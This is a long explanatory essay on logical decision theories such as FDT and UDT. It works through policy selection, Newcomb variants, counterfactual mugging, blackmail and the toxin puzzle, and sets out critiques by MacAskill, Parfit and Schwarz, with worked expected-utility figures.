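MacAskill's remaining objection is that a tiny change can switch FDT's advice by turning a lesion into a predictor, which he finds very implausible. Suppose some physical condition makes people likely to take one box and also mechanically puts money in the opaque box. An FDT agent should take both boxes. Now suppose instead that another person sees the condition, infers that the agent will take one box, and fills the opaque box accordingly. FDT's supporters would presumably want the agent to take one box. We can imagine a series of helpers between these cases who understand less and less of what they are doing. Somewhere in that series, FDT's advice would switch, even though neighboring helpers barely differ.

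Demski replies that every decision theory has switches like this. An agent who maximises expected utility changes her choice when one option's value rises from just below its rival's to just above it, and a CDT agent can switch when she becomes slightly more confident that one event causes another.

How far this answers MacAskill depends on whether dependence comes in degrees. Let D be the difference between the chance of a full box on the supposition that her function returns "one box" and the chance on the supposition that it returns "both boxes". Taking one box is then better by

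1,000,000D − 1,000.

If D rises gradually as the helper becomes more like a predictor, the advice switches at D = 0.001. Near that point the two options are almost equally good, so she loses almost nothing by choosing wrongly. But if a system either runs her function or does not, D could jump from 0 to 0.98. A trivial change in the helper would then take one-boxing from 1,000 worse than two-boxing to 979,000 better, and Demski's comparison would not cover that case.

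Uncertainty can smooth out the jump for the agent, since she can assign a probability to the helper tracking her decision. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* uses such probabilities, and also accepts that the advice may switch more than once as predictors improve. Its agent usually takes both boxes from a shrewd human judge of character, whose instinct is too crude to detect her exact policy, and takes one box from a predictor who simulates her. If she can tell whether she is in the simulation, she takes one box there and both in reality.

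## Why do some logical decision theories choose a policy before looking at the evidence?

An agent who treats the prediction as depending on her decision function will take only the opaque box from a good predictor, as long as that box is closed. If she can see the million inside it, she may take both boxes. She can agree that the prediction depended on her function and still reason that the million is already there and the thousand would be extra. Some logical decision theorists therefore say that the agent should choose a policy, a rule specifying what to do for each observation she might make, using the beliefs she held before she observed anything.

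### A ride out of the desert

Derek Parfit described a traveller stranded in a desert. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw 1,000 dollars there and give it to him. He cannot make her pay once they arrive, but he can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether she is lying. Being rescued is worth 1,000,000 dollars to her.

In the city, a CDT agent sees that paying would cost her 1,000 and gain her nothing, because the rescue is over. An EDT agent also sees no gain in paying, because she already knows that the driver rescued her. Paying would give her no further evidence of the rescue, and she would only learn that she was 1,000 poorer. Both agents can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave them there.

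If dying counts as 0 and the driver judges honest travellers as accurately as liars, someone who will pay can expect 0.99 × 999,000 = 989,010, and someone who will not can expect 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000. Before the driver questions her, an agent of either kind would therefore pay up to 979,010 for a bond that forced her to pay the driver. Once she had arrived, she would pay up to 1,000 to get rid of it.

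Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes has the same structure. Here the predictor puts the million in its box if he expects the agent to leave the thousand behind on seeing both boxes full. The outcomes line up as follows:

| | Hitchhiker | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted, and gives up the 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Trusted, and keeps the 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Not trusted | 0 | 1,000 |

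Every figure on the right is 1,000 higher than the one to its left. Adding the same amount to every outcome cannot change which choice is better, so an agent who cares only about these payoffs should either pay the driver and leave the thousand, or do neither. A bond is worth 979,010 in both problems.

Yet many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the visible thousand is vivid in one story and death in the desert is vivid in the other. A hitchhiker who refused to pay would also be betraying someone who had saved her life. They conclude that intuitions that depend this much on how the story is told deserve little trust. But the moral difference may be real. Someone who minds breaking a promise loses more than she keeps by refusing to pay, so for her the two columns no longer match.

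The words "on seeing both boxes full" prevent a contradiction. Suppose the predictor simply forecast how many boxes the agent would take, and her rule was to take one box if the million was missing and both if it was there. Any forecast he made would be wrong. In an early version of the problem by Gibbard and Harper, as Meacham retells it, people with such dispositions are not allowed to play. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* recommends a more general solution: let forecasts depend on the agent's rule for responding to what she sees, rather than on what she ends up doing.

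### Choosing from a list

Soares and Fallenstein describe policy selection as a procedure:

1. List every policy, meaning every way of assigning an available act to each possible observation.
2. Work out the expected utility of each policy from the beliefs held before any observation.
3. Take the policy with the highest score, look up the observation actually made, and do what the policy prescribes for it.

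With the transparent boxes there are two possible observations and two acts, so there are four policies. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, they score as follows:

| If the million is there | If it is missing | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the thousand | Take the thousand | 990,010 |
| Leave the thousand | Leave the thousand | 990,000 |
| Take both boxes | Take the thousand | 11,000 |
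| Take both boxes | Leave the thousand | 10,010 |

The agent chooses the policy in the top row before she looks at the evidence. She then follows it, leaving the thousand if she sees the million and taking the thousand if she doesn't.

CDT and EDT agents update on what they see and then choose the best act, which leads them to follow the policy in the third row. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent who selects policies can always act as if she had updated, but the reverse is not always true. The list of policies already includes whatever an updating agent would do, so searching the whole list cannot produce a lower score. However, the agent assigns that score before seeing the evidence, and if she then sees the million and follows the top row, she gets 1,000 less than she could have.

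Choosing a policy in advance usually leads to the same actions as updating on the evidence and then choosing. A policy's expected utility is a sum with one term for each possible observation, which is the probability of that observation multiplied by the expected utility of the response to it. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can choose her response to a forecast of rain without affecting how likely that forecast is, or what happens to her when the forecast is dry. She can therefore maximise each term separately, which amounts to updating and then choosing. The two methods lead to different choices when her response to one observation affects how likely she is to make it, as in the hitchhiker case, or what she receives after a different observation.

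An FDT agent gets the same answer by a slightly different route. Her graph has one node for what her function returns on seeing a full box and another for what it returns on seeing an empty one. When she sees the million, she sets the node for a full box and leaves the other alone. Let q be the probability that she would take both boxes on finding the million missing. Her sums are:

Leave the thousand: 990,000 + 10q

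Take both boxes: 10,010 + 990q

Leaving the thousand is better whatever q is. She can see that the box is full, but when she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines a situation in which she would probably see an empty one. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a formulation in which the agent chooses the whole policy at once. They use the simpler formulation because, as far as they can tell, the difference matters only when several agents are involved.

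### Two separate changes

In a mechanised causal graph, each variable has a second node for the mechanism that governs it. The mechanism behind the agent's act is her decision rule. With transparent boxes, an arrow runs from her rule to the prediction, because the predictor forecasts how she would respond, and another runs from the prediction to her act, because she sees what he has done. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* uses such graphs to compare these two quantities:

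CDT: E(U | do(act = a), observation = o)

FDT: E(U | do(rule = r))

The CDT agent intervenes on her act. The FDT agent intervenes on her rule and also stops conditioning on what she has observed. Without both changes, she would take both boxes. If she chose a rule but still took the full box as given, the prediction would be settled, and a rule of taking both boxes would be worth 1,001,000, compared with 1,000,000 for leaving the thousand. If she ignored what she saw but still chose an act, taking both would again be better by 1,000, because intervening on the act cuts it off from her rule and so leaves the chance of a full box the same either way.

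The paper calls theories "updateless" if their followers choose a rule without conditioning on observations, and "updateful" otherwise. Each kind can be evidential, causal or functional, which makes six theories:

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Copy prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
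| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

A follower of updateful FDT takes every logical connection into account but still takes both boxes once she can see the million. A follower of updateless CDT takes only the million, because a different rule would have caused a different prediction. But she defects against her copy, since neither player's rule physically causes the other's. Soares and Fallenstein find that she also gives in to Retro Blackmail, where the researcher works from the original source code. So neither choosing policies nor accounting for logical dependence is enough on its own.

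Updateless EDT may appeal to anyone worried about logical counterfactuals, because its followers treat their rule as evidence and never have to suppose that a function returned something it does not return. They need only statistics on how agents with various rules have fared. According to the paper, updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, and the two seem to disagree only in cases that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking lesion. Updateless CDT is also easier to apply than FDT, because one could in principle learn what it requires from an experiment that randomly assigned rules to similar agents.

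*The entangled dimensions of decision theory* similarly treats the relation between choices made before and after receiving information as a separate dimension from what an agent supposes when she considers an option.

### A coin that has already landed

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes an agent who, unlike the hitchhiker, is asked to pay without having received anything. Omega, a perfectly honest being who can predict what people would do, tells her that it tossed a fair coin and is asking her for $100 because the coin came up tails. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if she was someone who would pay the $100 on tails.

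Nesov rules out the ordinary reasons to pay. The agent will never meet Omega again, and her choice has no other consequences. The coin is deterministic, so she cannot suppose that it landed heads in a parallel world. She first hears of the game after the toss, so she had no chance to sign a contract beforehand that would make her lose 1,000 dollars if she refused.

Both CDT and EDT agents keep their money, since on tails they are comparing −100 with 0. An agent who selects policies goes back to her beliefs before the toss:

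Pay if asked: 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950

Refuse if asked: 0

She pays, and this can be the better policy even if Omega is sometimes wrong. If Omega forecasts correctly with probability r, paying is worth 5,000r − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − r), so paying is better whenever r is above 0.505.

CDT and EDT agents stop being willing to commit to paying at different points. The LessWrong entry *Updateless Decision Theory* supposes that Omega scans the agent to simulate her. A CDT agent will commit to paying only before the scan, while she can still influence what the simulation does. An EDT agent will commit at any time until she learns how the coin landed, provided she regards her choice as evidence of the simulation's choice. A policy-selecting agent who recognises the logical link between her choice and the simulation's will pay no matter how late she learns of the game.

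A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a rival being, No-mega, who gives 10,000 dollars to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let p be the chance that the agent meets No-mega and 1 − p the chance that she meets Omega. A policy of paying is then worth 4,950(1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. Other commenters replied that No-mega is irrelevant once Omega has appeared. That reply is open only to an agent who updates. A policy-selecting agent has to count No-mega too, because she scores policies by what she believed before either being appeared. Her answer therefore depends on which earlier beliefs she uses, and how to choose them is still an open question.

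### Refusing to pay a blackmailer

Policy selection has a more practical use against threats. Soares and Fallenstein's Counterfactual Blackmail problem involves the same virus and sums of money as Retro Blackmail, but the researcher perfectly predicts the AI system's behavior from its current source code.

Once the virus is out, a system that follows CDT pays, because paying loses it 100 million and refusing would lose it 150 million. The researcher can foresee this, so he releases the virus. A system that selects policies instead compares a rule of paying, under which it faces the threat and loses 100 million, with a rule of refusing, under which the researcher leaves it alone and it loses nothing. It therefore refuses, and would still refuse if the virus were already running. Soares and Fallenstein say the system acts as if it could not tell whether it was observing the real virus or was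 only part of the researcher's prediction. It does not have to believe that it may be part of a prediction, unlike the agent who takes one box because she may be a simulation.

A blackmailer who makes mistakes is a harder case. Yudkowsky and Soares describe one who demands 1,000 dollars to stop a program that would do 1,000,000 dollars of damage. If e is the probability that the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for someone who would pay, a policy of refusing loses 1,000,000e dollars on average. A policy of paying always attracts the threat and loses 1,000 dollars. An FDT agent therefore refuses if e is below 0.1 per cent and pays if it is above. At 0.09 per cent, the policy of refusing loses 900 dollars on average, so the agent refuses even with the letter in hand, knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that the damage will follow.

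In general, refusing is the better policy if e is less than the demand divided by the damage. For the researcher with the virus, that ratio is two thirds, so the system should refuse him even if he is wrong about refusers slightly more than half the time. When the demand is small relative to the damage, refusing is better only if the blackmailer is far more accurate. An FDT agent therefore gives in to some threats, such as a small demand from a blackmailer who often misjudges refusers.

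EDT agents are vulnerable to another kind of extortion. In Soares and Fallenstein's Evidential Blackmail, the system assigns a 0.4 per cent probability to a scandal that would cost it 150 million. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the system would pay him 100 million on request. He sends the request only if either there is no scandal and he predicts the system would pay, or there is a scandal and he predicts it would not. He explains all this in the message.

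An EDT agent who reads the message reasons that paying would mean there was no scandal and a loss of 100 million, while refusing would mean there was one and a loss of 150 million. It pays, although its payment has no effect on the scandal. Scored in advance, the two policies lose, in millions:

Pay: 0.004 × 150 + 0.996 × 100 = 100.2

Refuse: 0.004 × 150 = 0.6

An agent who selects policies refuses. A CDT agent refuses too without selecting a policy, because it knows that paying cannot prevent the scandal.

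The same reasoning can favour carrying out threats. *Updateless Decision Theory* gives the example of Alice, who says she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Suppose she would lose 100 from a theft and a further 300 from retaliating, and that Bob would steal with a probability of 5 per cent if she were sure to retaliate and 90 per cent if she were not. Her average loss is 0.05 × 400 = 20 if her policy is to retaliate and 0.9 × 100 = 90 if it is to let the theft go. If Alice would retaliate and Bob does not steal, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing only their own strategy. Game theorists usually discard this equilibrium because once Bob had stolen something, Alice would only lose more by retaliating. They require subgame perfection, meaning that a strategy must be rational at every point the game might reach, but an agent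 who selects policies ignores this requirement.

### From Gauthier to updateless decision theory

Soares and Fallenstein trace policy selection to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued in a 1994 essay on assurances and threats that people should decide by choosing among overall policies. Meacham later gave the idea a formula in committal decision theory, the rule that keeps Eve in the garden, which he renamed cohesive decision theory in the published paper. It ranks each comprehensive strategy S by

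P₀(w₁ if S) × U₀(w₁) + P₀(w₂ if S) × U₀(w₂) + …

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the ways the world might be, and P₀ and U₀ are the agent's initial probabilities and utilities. What she has learned still counts, since a strategy can assign different acts to different states of belief, but it does not affect how she ranks the strategies. Meacham also gives a version with her current utilities, averaged over what she now thinks her initial probabilities might have been. One can read the "if" causally or evidentially, so his rule covers updateless CDT and updateless EDT but says nothing about logical dependence.

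In 2009, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote on LessWrong, combined policy choice with logical dependence in updateless decision theory (UDT). Yudkowsky had not yet published his timeless decision theory, and Dai tried to assemble a similar theory from ideas discussed on the site. Dai modelled UDT on EDT, whereas Yudkowsky started from CDT.

In the first version, UDT 1.0, an agent who has made an observation chooses the act with the highest expected utility, calculated without using that observation. Dai found that she can fail to coordinate with herself. *Updateless Decision Theory* describes a case in which someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers her a choice of 10 or 20 dollars. He also simulates what she would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays her nothing if the two choices differ. Let c be the probability she gives to choosing 20 in the other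 case. Choosing 20 is worth 20c and choosing 10 is worth 10(1 − c), so she chooses 10 if c is below one third.

Dai's correction, UDT 1.1, has the agent choose her answers for heads and tails together. Asking for 20 in both cases is worth 20, asking for 10 in both cases is worth 10, and asking for different amounts is worth nothing, so she chooses 20 for both and always gets it. An FDT agent who sets one node at a time could make the same mistake as a UDT 1.0 agent, which is a reason to prefer the version of FDT that chooses whole policies.

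### A program that scores policies

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests a related design in software. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents that cannot describe their world exactly, perhaps because it contains other agents that predict them. Such an agent scores each policy by the worst case it cannot rule out.

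They gave the program a version of Newcomb's problem with 1 dollar in the transparent box and either 10 dollars or nothing in the opaque one. The program chose a probability of one-boxing, and a predictor whose accuracy α ranged from 0.5 to 1 responded to that probability. Always taking only the opaque box earns 10α dollars on average and always taking both earns 11 − 10α, so one-boxing is better when α is above 0.55. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes, the program consistently chose the better policy and earned the corresponding amount. With a perfect predictor, that amount is 10 dollars, compared with 1 dollar for always taking both boxes.

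The experiment is relevant to only one of the two changes that make up policy selection. The program received no observations before it chose, so it had none to set aside. It also had the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it could calculate its choice without learning anything new.

Aryal and colleagues' rule for learning from observations is closer to updatelessness. When an observation eliminates some possibilities, an agent who updates in the usual way stops counting what she could have gained in them. Under their rule, she adds that value to a running constant. They did not apply the rule to counterfactual mugging, but it would lead her to pay if the constant may vary with the policy. After tails, an ordinary agent compares −100 for paying with 0 for refusing. An agent who had kept the value of the heads branch would compare 5,000 − 50 with 0.

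### Paying not to know

Economists commonly hold that a rational agent should never expect free information to make her worse off, because she can ignore it if it is useless or misleading. EDT agents violate this principle. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent facing transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold. If the predictor knows about the blindfold and forecasts what she will do while wearing it, she faces the original Newcomb's problem, where she takes one box and expects 990,000. She expects only 11,000 without the blindfold, so it is worth 979,000 to her.

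In Arntzenius's baseball bets, hearing the announcements turns an EDT agent's expected gain of $0.70 per game into an expected loss of the same size, so she would pay up to $1.40 per game for earplugs. Likewise, the system that receives the researcher's message about the scandal would pay up to $99.6 million for a filter that deleted the message unread.

An agent who selects policies has no use for any of these. She can still do whatever she could have done without the information, by following a policy that prescribes the same act for every observation. Looking gives her more policies to choose from and removes none, so her best policy cannot score lower. With transparent boxes, the policy of leaving the thousand whatever she sees is worth 990,000 dollars in expectation, the same as if she were blindfolded. The best policy is to take the thousand only when she sees that the million is missing,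 which happens in the one case in a hundred where the predictor misjudges her. That policy is worth 990,010 dollars, so seeing the boxes is worth 10 dollars to her.

This reasoning assumes that nobody reacts to whether she looks. If a predictor emptied the box of anyone not wearing a blindfold, she would have a reason to wear one. She would then pay to avoid the predictor's response to her looking, whereas the EDT agent pays to avoid her own response to what she would see.

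## Should you act as you would have committed to act once the occasion has come?

An agent who selects policies will sometimes knowingly make herself worse off. For example, she hands the driver 1,000 dollars once she is safe in the city, and gets nothing for it. If this is rational, there should be an argument for it that she can accept in the city as well as in the desert.

The best-known argument starts from the bond she would have bought. In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, Joe Carlsmith imagines a traveller who rigs up a bomb that will blow off her arm in the city unless she pays. She would want the bomb, because the driver would then believe her. Carlsmith asks why she doesn't leave out the bomb and just pay. In steps, the argument is:

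1. Before anyone predicts what she will do, it is rational for the agent to bind herself to the act, because she can expect a better outcome if she does.
2. If she would predictably do the act without a bond, she would get the same outcome and save the price of the bond.
3. So it is rational for her to be someone who will do the act without a bond.
4. If it is rational to be someone who will do an act on a certain occasion, it is rational to do the act when that occasion comes.
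5. So it is rational for her to do the act.

Causal decision theorists accept premise 1 and can accept premise 2, which only compares what two kinds of agent receive. Most reject premise 4, which bases a judgement about what to do on a judgement about what kind of person to be.

Premise 4 may be too strong as it stands. In an example from Parfit (2001), *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, a father takes a drug that makes him irrational so that a robber's threats will not work on him. He benefits from being disposed to act madly for a quarter of an hour, but the robber sees him take the drug and knows what it does, so the mad acts themselves achieve nothing further. In one of them, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. David Gauthier, whose view Parfit is criticising, would count even this as rational, because it comes from a disposition that benefits the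 father. Parfit finds that hard to believe. A defender of the argument who agrees with Parfit can restrict premise 4 to cases where the agent benefits because someone foresees that very act. The restricted premise still covers the traveller in the desert, because the driver cares whether the traveller will pay, but it excludes burning the manuscripts, which the robber does not care about.

### Intending to drink a toxin

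Philosophers argued about premise 4 long before anyone proposed a logical decision theory. Their main example was the toxin puzzle, in which someone can win a million dollars just by intending to drink a toxin that would make her ill for a day. In Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), a brain scanner checks for the intention at midnight, and the money reaches her account hours before she would have to drink. The contract also forbids her from binding herself to drink in any way, so she may not hire a killer to shoot her if she fails to drink, sign her wealth over to the political party she likes least, or pay a hypnotist to plant the intention.

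She can only form the intention by deciding to drink, which is hard. If she plans to form the intention and drop it after midnight, she does not intend to drink. Kavka concludes that intentions depend on reasons for acting, much as beliefs depend on evidence. The prize gives her a reason to intend to drink, but she has no reason to actually drink, so she cannot form the intention at will. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports wide, though not universal, agreement that an ordinary rational agent could not form the intention just by deciding to.

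If that is right, an agent who rejects premise 4 may be unable to benefit from premise 3. She believes that drinking would be irrational and expects to be rational tomorrow, so she can't expect to drink. To win the money without a trick, she would have to believe that drinking will be rational.

### Resolute choice

Gauthier and the philosopher Edward McClennen hold that it will be. On their view, known as resolute choice, an agent can have reason to carry out a plan she did well to adopt, even when another act would now suit her preferences better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, they judge ways of deliberating by how well these serve the agent's concerns, and judge an act by whether the best way of deliberating would lead to it. An agent who sticks to good plans will get the million and then drink, while one who always picks the best act available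 at the moment will not get the money.

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, adapts an example from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week after that, and both would gain by harvesting together. The farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so once his neighbour has helped him, helping in return would take work and gain him nothing. The neighbour can tell whether the farmer is sincere. If the farmer considers each act on its own, he cannot sincerely promise to help, and both men harvest alone.

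The farmer would do best to promise sincerely, accept the help and then leave. But Gauthier points out that the farmer cannot plan this, because his promise would not be sincere if he already meant to leave. The best plan he can choose is to promise and then keep his word. Gauthier thinks this gives the farmer a reason to help when the time comes, and that this reason outweighs the work he would save by leaving.

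Gauthier defends drinking the toxin in the same way. Suppose the billionaire did accept a bond, but the only one available was a night strapped to a couch with a tube that would release the toxin into one's mouth at eight in the morning. That would be worth it for a million dollars. Gauthier argues that it must then be rational simply to decide to drink, since this gets the same money without the miserable night. He replies to those who call drinking mad that he thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin."

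Michael Bratman, another philosopher of planning, disagrees. He thinks that a rational agent should consider how she will see things when her plan is complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to a man who wears a device with 1,001 settings. Each week he can turn it up one setting and receive 10,000 dollars, but he can never turn it back down. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but the highest ones are agony. If he plans to stop early and does so, he will be glad of it later. Someone who drinks the toxin will look back on an illness that gained her nothing, since she already had the money. There is wide agreement that the man should stop, but no such agreement that anyone should drink the toxin.

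### Does a good intention justify the act?

Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, states the principle that resolute choosers need: if it is rational to intend to do something in certain circumstances, it is rational to do it when they arise, whatever one then prefers. This is premise 4 applied to intentions instead of kinds of person.

Levy objects that an intention is normally rational because the intended act is. In the toxin puzzle, the intention is rational because of the payment for having it, and drinking earns nothing. He also finds Gauthier's position inconsistent. Gauthier calls the plan of intending and drinking rational because it leads to a million dollars and a day's illness, which is better than the nothing that the alternative plan leads to. By the same standard, drinking is worse than not drinking by a day's illness. Gauthier would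 have to explain why the comparison between plans determines which acts within them are rational, and Levy finds no argument for this in Gauthier's work.

David Lewis had made a similar point about nuclear deterrence. It might be rational to intend to retaliate, if the intention prevents an attack, but irrational to retaliate once the attack has come. Gauthier answered that acts necessary to a rational policy cannot be irrational. Parfit replied that the acts are not necessary, because the intention alone is enough for the policy to succeed, and the acts that follow are "merely the unwelcome side-effects."

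Logical decision theorists can answer Parfit in a way Gauthier could not. They hold that a good prediction depends on what the agent's decision procedure returns on the occasion. If so, paying the driver is not a side-effect, because the driver would not have stopped for a traveller whose procedure returned "keep the money". The answer fits the toxin puzzle less well, because the scanner detects what the agent intends at midnight, not what she will do. It applies if she forms her intentions by working out what she will decide tomorrow. If her intentions can differ from her later decisions, she can be paid for an intention she never carries out, and drinking is a side-effect.

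Parfit also reports Shelly Kagan's objection to an early version of Gauthier's argument. Gauthier began from the standard theory that one should do what is best for oneself, and argued that believing a different theory would be best for oneself. Kagan objected that if the standard theory is true, the new one is false, and if the standard theory is false, it does not matter what it recommends believing. This objection applies to the argument from precommitment only for those who treat the bond's value under CDT as their evidence for a rival theory. A CDT agent does use CDT to value the bond, but the argument's first premise doesn't depend on CDT, since an EDT agent or a follower of a logical decision theory would also value a bond for someone who would otherwise refuse to pay.

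### A bomb in the box

The hitchhiker loses 1,000 dollars by acting as she would have committed to act. MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a case in which an agent would lose her life by doing so. She must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs her 100 dollars. Left is free, but it contains a bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to find out which box she would take. The predictor put a bomb in Left if she expected the agent to take Right, and otherwise put nothing in it. She was wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. According to a note, she predicted that the agent would take Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

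Suppose that the simulated agent also saw a bomb, and that the agent regards burning to death as being as bad as losing a trillion dollars. If her policy is to take Left even when she sees a bomb, she burns only if the predictor made a mistake, so her expected loss is

10⁻²⁴ × 10¹² = 10⁻¹² dollars,

or a trillionth of a dollar. If her policy is to take Right when she sees a bomb, she will almost certainly see one and pay 100 dollars. Once she has seen it, the figures are very different:

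| | Expected loss before the prediction | Loss once she sees the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | a trillionth of a dollar | a trillion dollars |
| Take Right | almost 100 dollars | 100 dollars |

Before the prediction, a CDT agent would pay almost 100 dollars for a device that made her take Left, but once she faced the bomb, she would pay almost a trillion dollars to get rid of the device. At that point, CDT and EDT both recommend Right. FDT recommends Left, and would still do so if she thought burning to death many times worse, because the policies of taking Left and taking Right are equally good only when the loss from burning reaches about 10²⁶ dollars.

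MacAskill thinks this refutes FDT, because FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what each of her acts would lead to should choose the act with the best result. Expected utility is a way of handling uncertainty, and in such a case she has none.

But the principle also rules out paying the driver. In the city, the traveller is certain that she is alive and that paying would only cost her 1,000 dollars. Anyone who thinks paying is rational, and not just honest, has already given up Guaranteed Payoffs. In Bomb, violating the principle means losing one's life instead of 1,000 dollars.

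### The gambler who lost

Abram Demski replies in comments on the critique that agents who take Left almost never see a bomb. If eight billion of them each faced the problem once a day, one would burn about every 340 billion years. The same number of people taking Right would each pay $100 nearly every day. Demski compares the critics to a gambler who takes a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favor, loses, and complains that it was a bad bet. He argues that a decision theorist should ask how people get into a situation and judge a policy by how it does across all the ways things could have gone.

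The critics can answer that a gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide, whereas the agent can still take Right. The bomb was unlikely, so she should be surprised to see it, but it is no less dangerous. Demski's standard shows that taking Left is part of the best policy, which MacAskill can accept, but not that she should carry out the policy in the one case where it kills her.

UDT's recommendation also depends on what the simulated agent saw. Wei Dai, who began updateless decision theory (UDT), points out in the same discussion that MacAskill never specifies this. If she saw an empty box, she took Left, and the predictor must have made a mistake. What the agent does on seeing a bomb then had no effect on the prediction, so UDT also recommends Right.

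A small doubt about the predictor has the same effect. Suppose that, before seeing anything, the agent gave probability f to the predictor being a fraud who put a bomb in Left for everyone. A policy of taking Left would then have an expected cost of about f × 10¹² dollars, which is worse than paying $100 if f is above one in ten billion. Almost anyone would think fraud at least that likely, so a real person who selected policies would take Right. FDT recommends Left only to someone who is far more confident in the story than she could be in anything she had merely heard.

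Dai also finds a version of the objection that he thinks works for humans. If the simulated agent saw a bomb too, the agent cannot tell whether she is the simulation. Suppose she cares only about what happens to herself, whichever of the two she is. If she is the simulation, she will cease to exist whatever she does, and if she is real, taking Left will burn her. So she should take Right. UDT cannot express this kind of selfishness, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". Another commenter replies that even a selfish person would bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. Dai agrees, but says she could still defend taking Right "given that no binding commitment was in fact made," and he is not sure how to answer her.

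### Gauthier's way out

Gauthier, the best-known defender of keeping commitments, would not take Left either. In a case that Parfit put to him in the 1980s, two people on a desert island can each tell what the other is disposed to do. The first uses bomb threats to try to enslave the second, who protects himself by becoming disposed to ignore all threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless the second gives him a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational for the second to refuse and die.

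By 1994 he had changed his mind. In *Assure and Threaten*, an agent should keep a commitment only if she expects to end up better off by keeping it than if she had never made any. This lets her keep promises that have paid off and abandon those that have turned out badly. Applied to the cases so far, and assuming that she really did commit herself beforehand, the test gives these results:

| | If she keeps the commitment | If she had never made one | Keep it? |
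|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin, with the money paid | A million and a day's illness | Nothing | Yes |
| Driver, in the city | Alive, 1,000 poorer | Left in the desert | Yes |
| Omega's coin, after tails | 100 poorer | No loss | No |
| Bomb in Left | Burns to death | 100 poorer | No |

Logical decision theorists would keep all four. They would also keep commitments the agent never made but would have made if she had thought of them in time. Gauthier's reasons, however, come from intentions she actually formed.

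Gauthier himself shows that his test can leave an agent worse off. Suppose the farmer will value the exchange of help at 8 with probability 0.8 and at 0 otherwise, while harvesting alone is worth 5. Exchanging help is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 on average, so he would like to promise it. But if he is unlucky, keeping his promise will leave him with 0 instead of 5, and by Gauthier's test he should break it. He can therefore promise to help only if he is lucky. His neighbour values receiving help at 10 and harvesting alone at 9. A promise that holds four times in five is worth only 8 to the neighbour, so he declines. The farmer gets 5, and would have paid up to 1.4 for a bond that guaranteed his help.

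Gauthier partly repairs this by applying the test to general policies. A firm that always retaliates against price cuts may lose by retaliating today and still be better off than if it had never had the policy. He makes an exception for "apocalyptic" threats, where carrying out the threat would lose more than the policy could ever have gained. Parfit objects that past gains are a strange reason to accept a present disaster. Suppose that ignoring threats saved the islander's life long ago, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. He is better off for having had the disposition, but it would be absurd for him to ignore a threat now and die over a coconut.

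### Blackmail and a miserable father

Schwarz thinks FDT gives "insane" advice even when nobody's life is at stake. In his example, someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if it became public, and he can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer one dollar. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and the victim knows that he will never be in such a situation again. An FDT agent refuses to pay, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz replies that the victim has already been blackmailed, so he can no longer avoid it by refusing.

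When a blackmailer demands one dollar and threatens ruin as bad as losing a million, FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer misjudges refusers less than once in a million cases. But a victim who then refuses takes a million-dollar loss to save one dollar. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

Schwarz also questions whether FDT agents do better. Among people who have already received the demand, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. FDT agents do better only if one also counts how rarely they receive demands. He thinks it reasonable to count this, as an engineer would when choosing a decision rule for a machine, but the engineer's choice would then depend on the world the machine would operate in.

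In another of his cases, called Procreation, a man knows that having children would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose he values a happy life at 100, a miserable one at 60 and never existing at 0, and thinks that if FDT advised against children there would be an even chance that he did not exist. Following FDT, he compares

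Have a child: 60

Have none: 0.5 × 100 = 50

and has a child. A CDT agent in his place compares 60 with 100 and stays childless and happy. Schwarz concludes that FDT agents can do worse because they count the effects of what FDT recommends to everyone, and not just the effects of their own dispositions.

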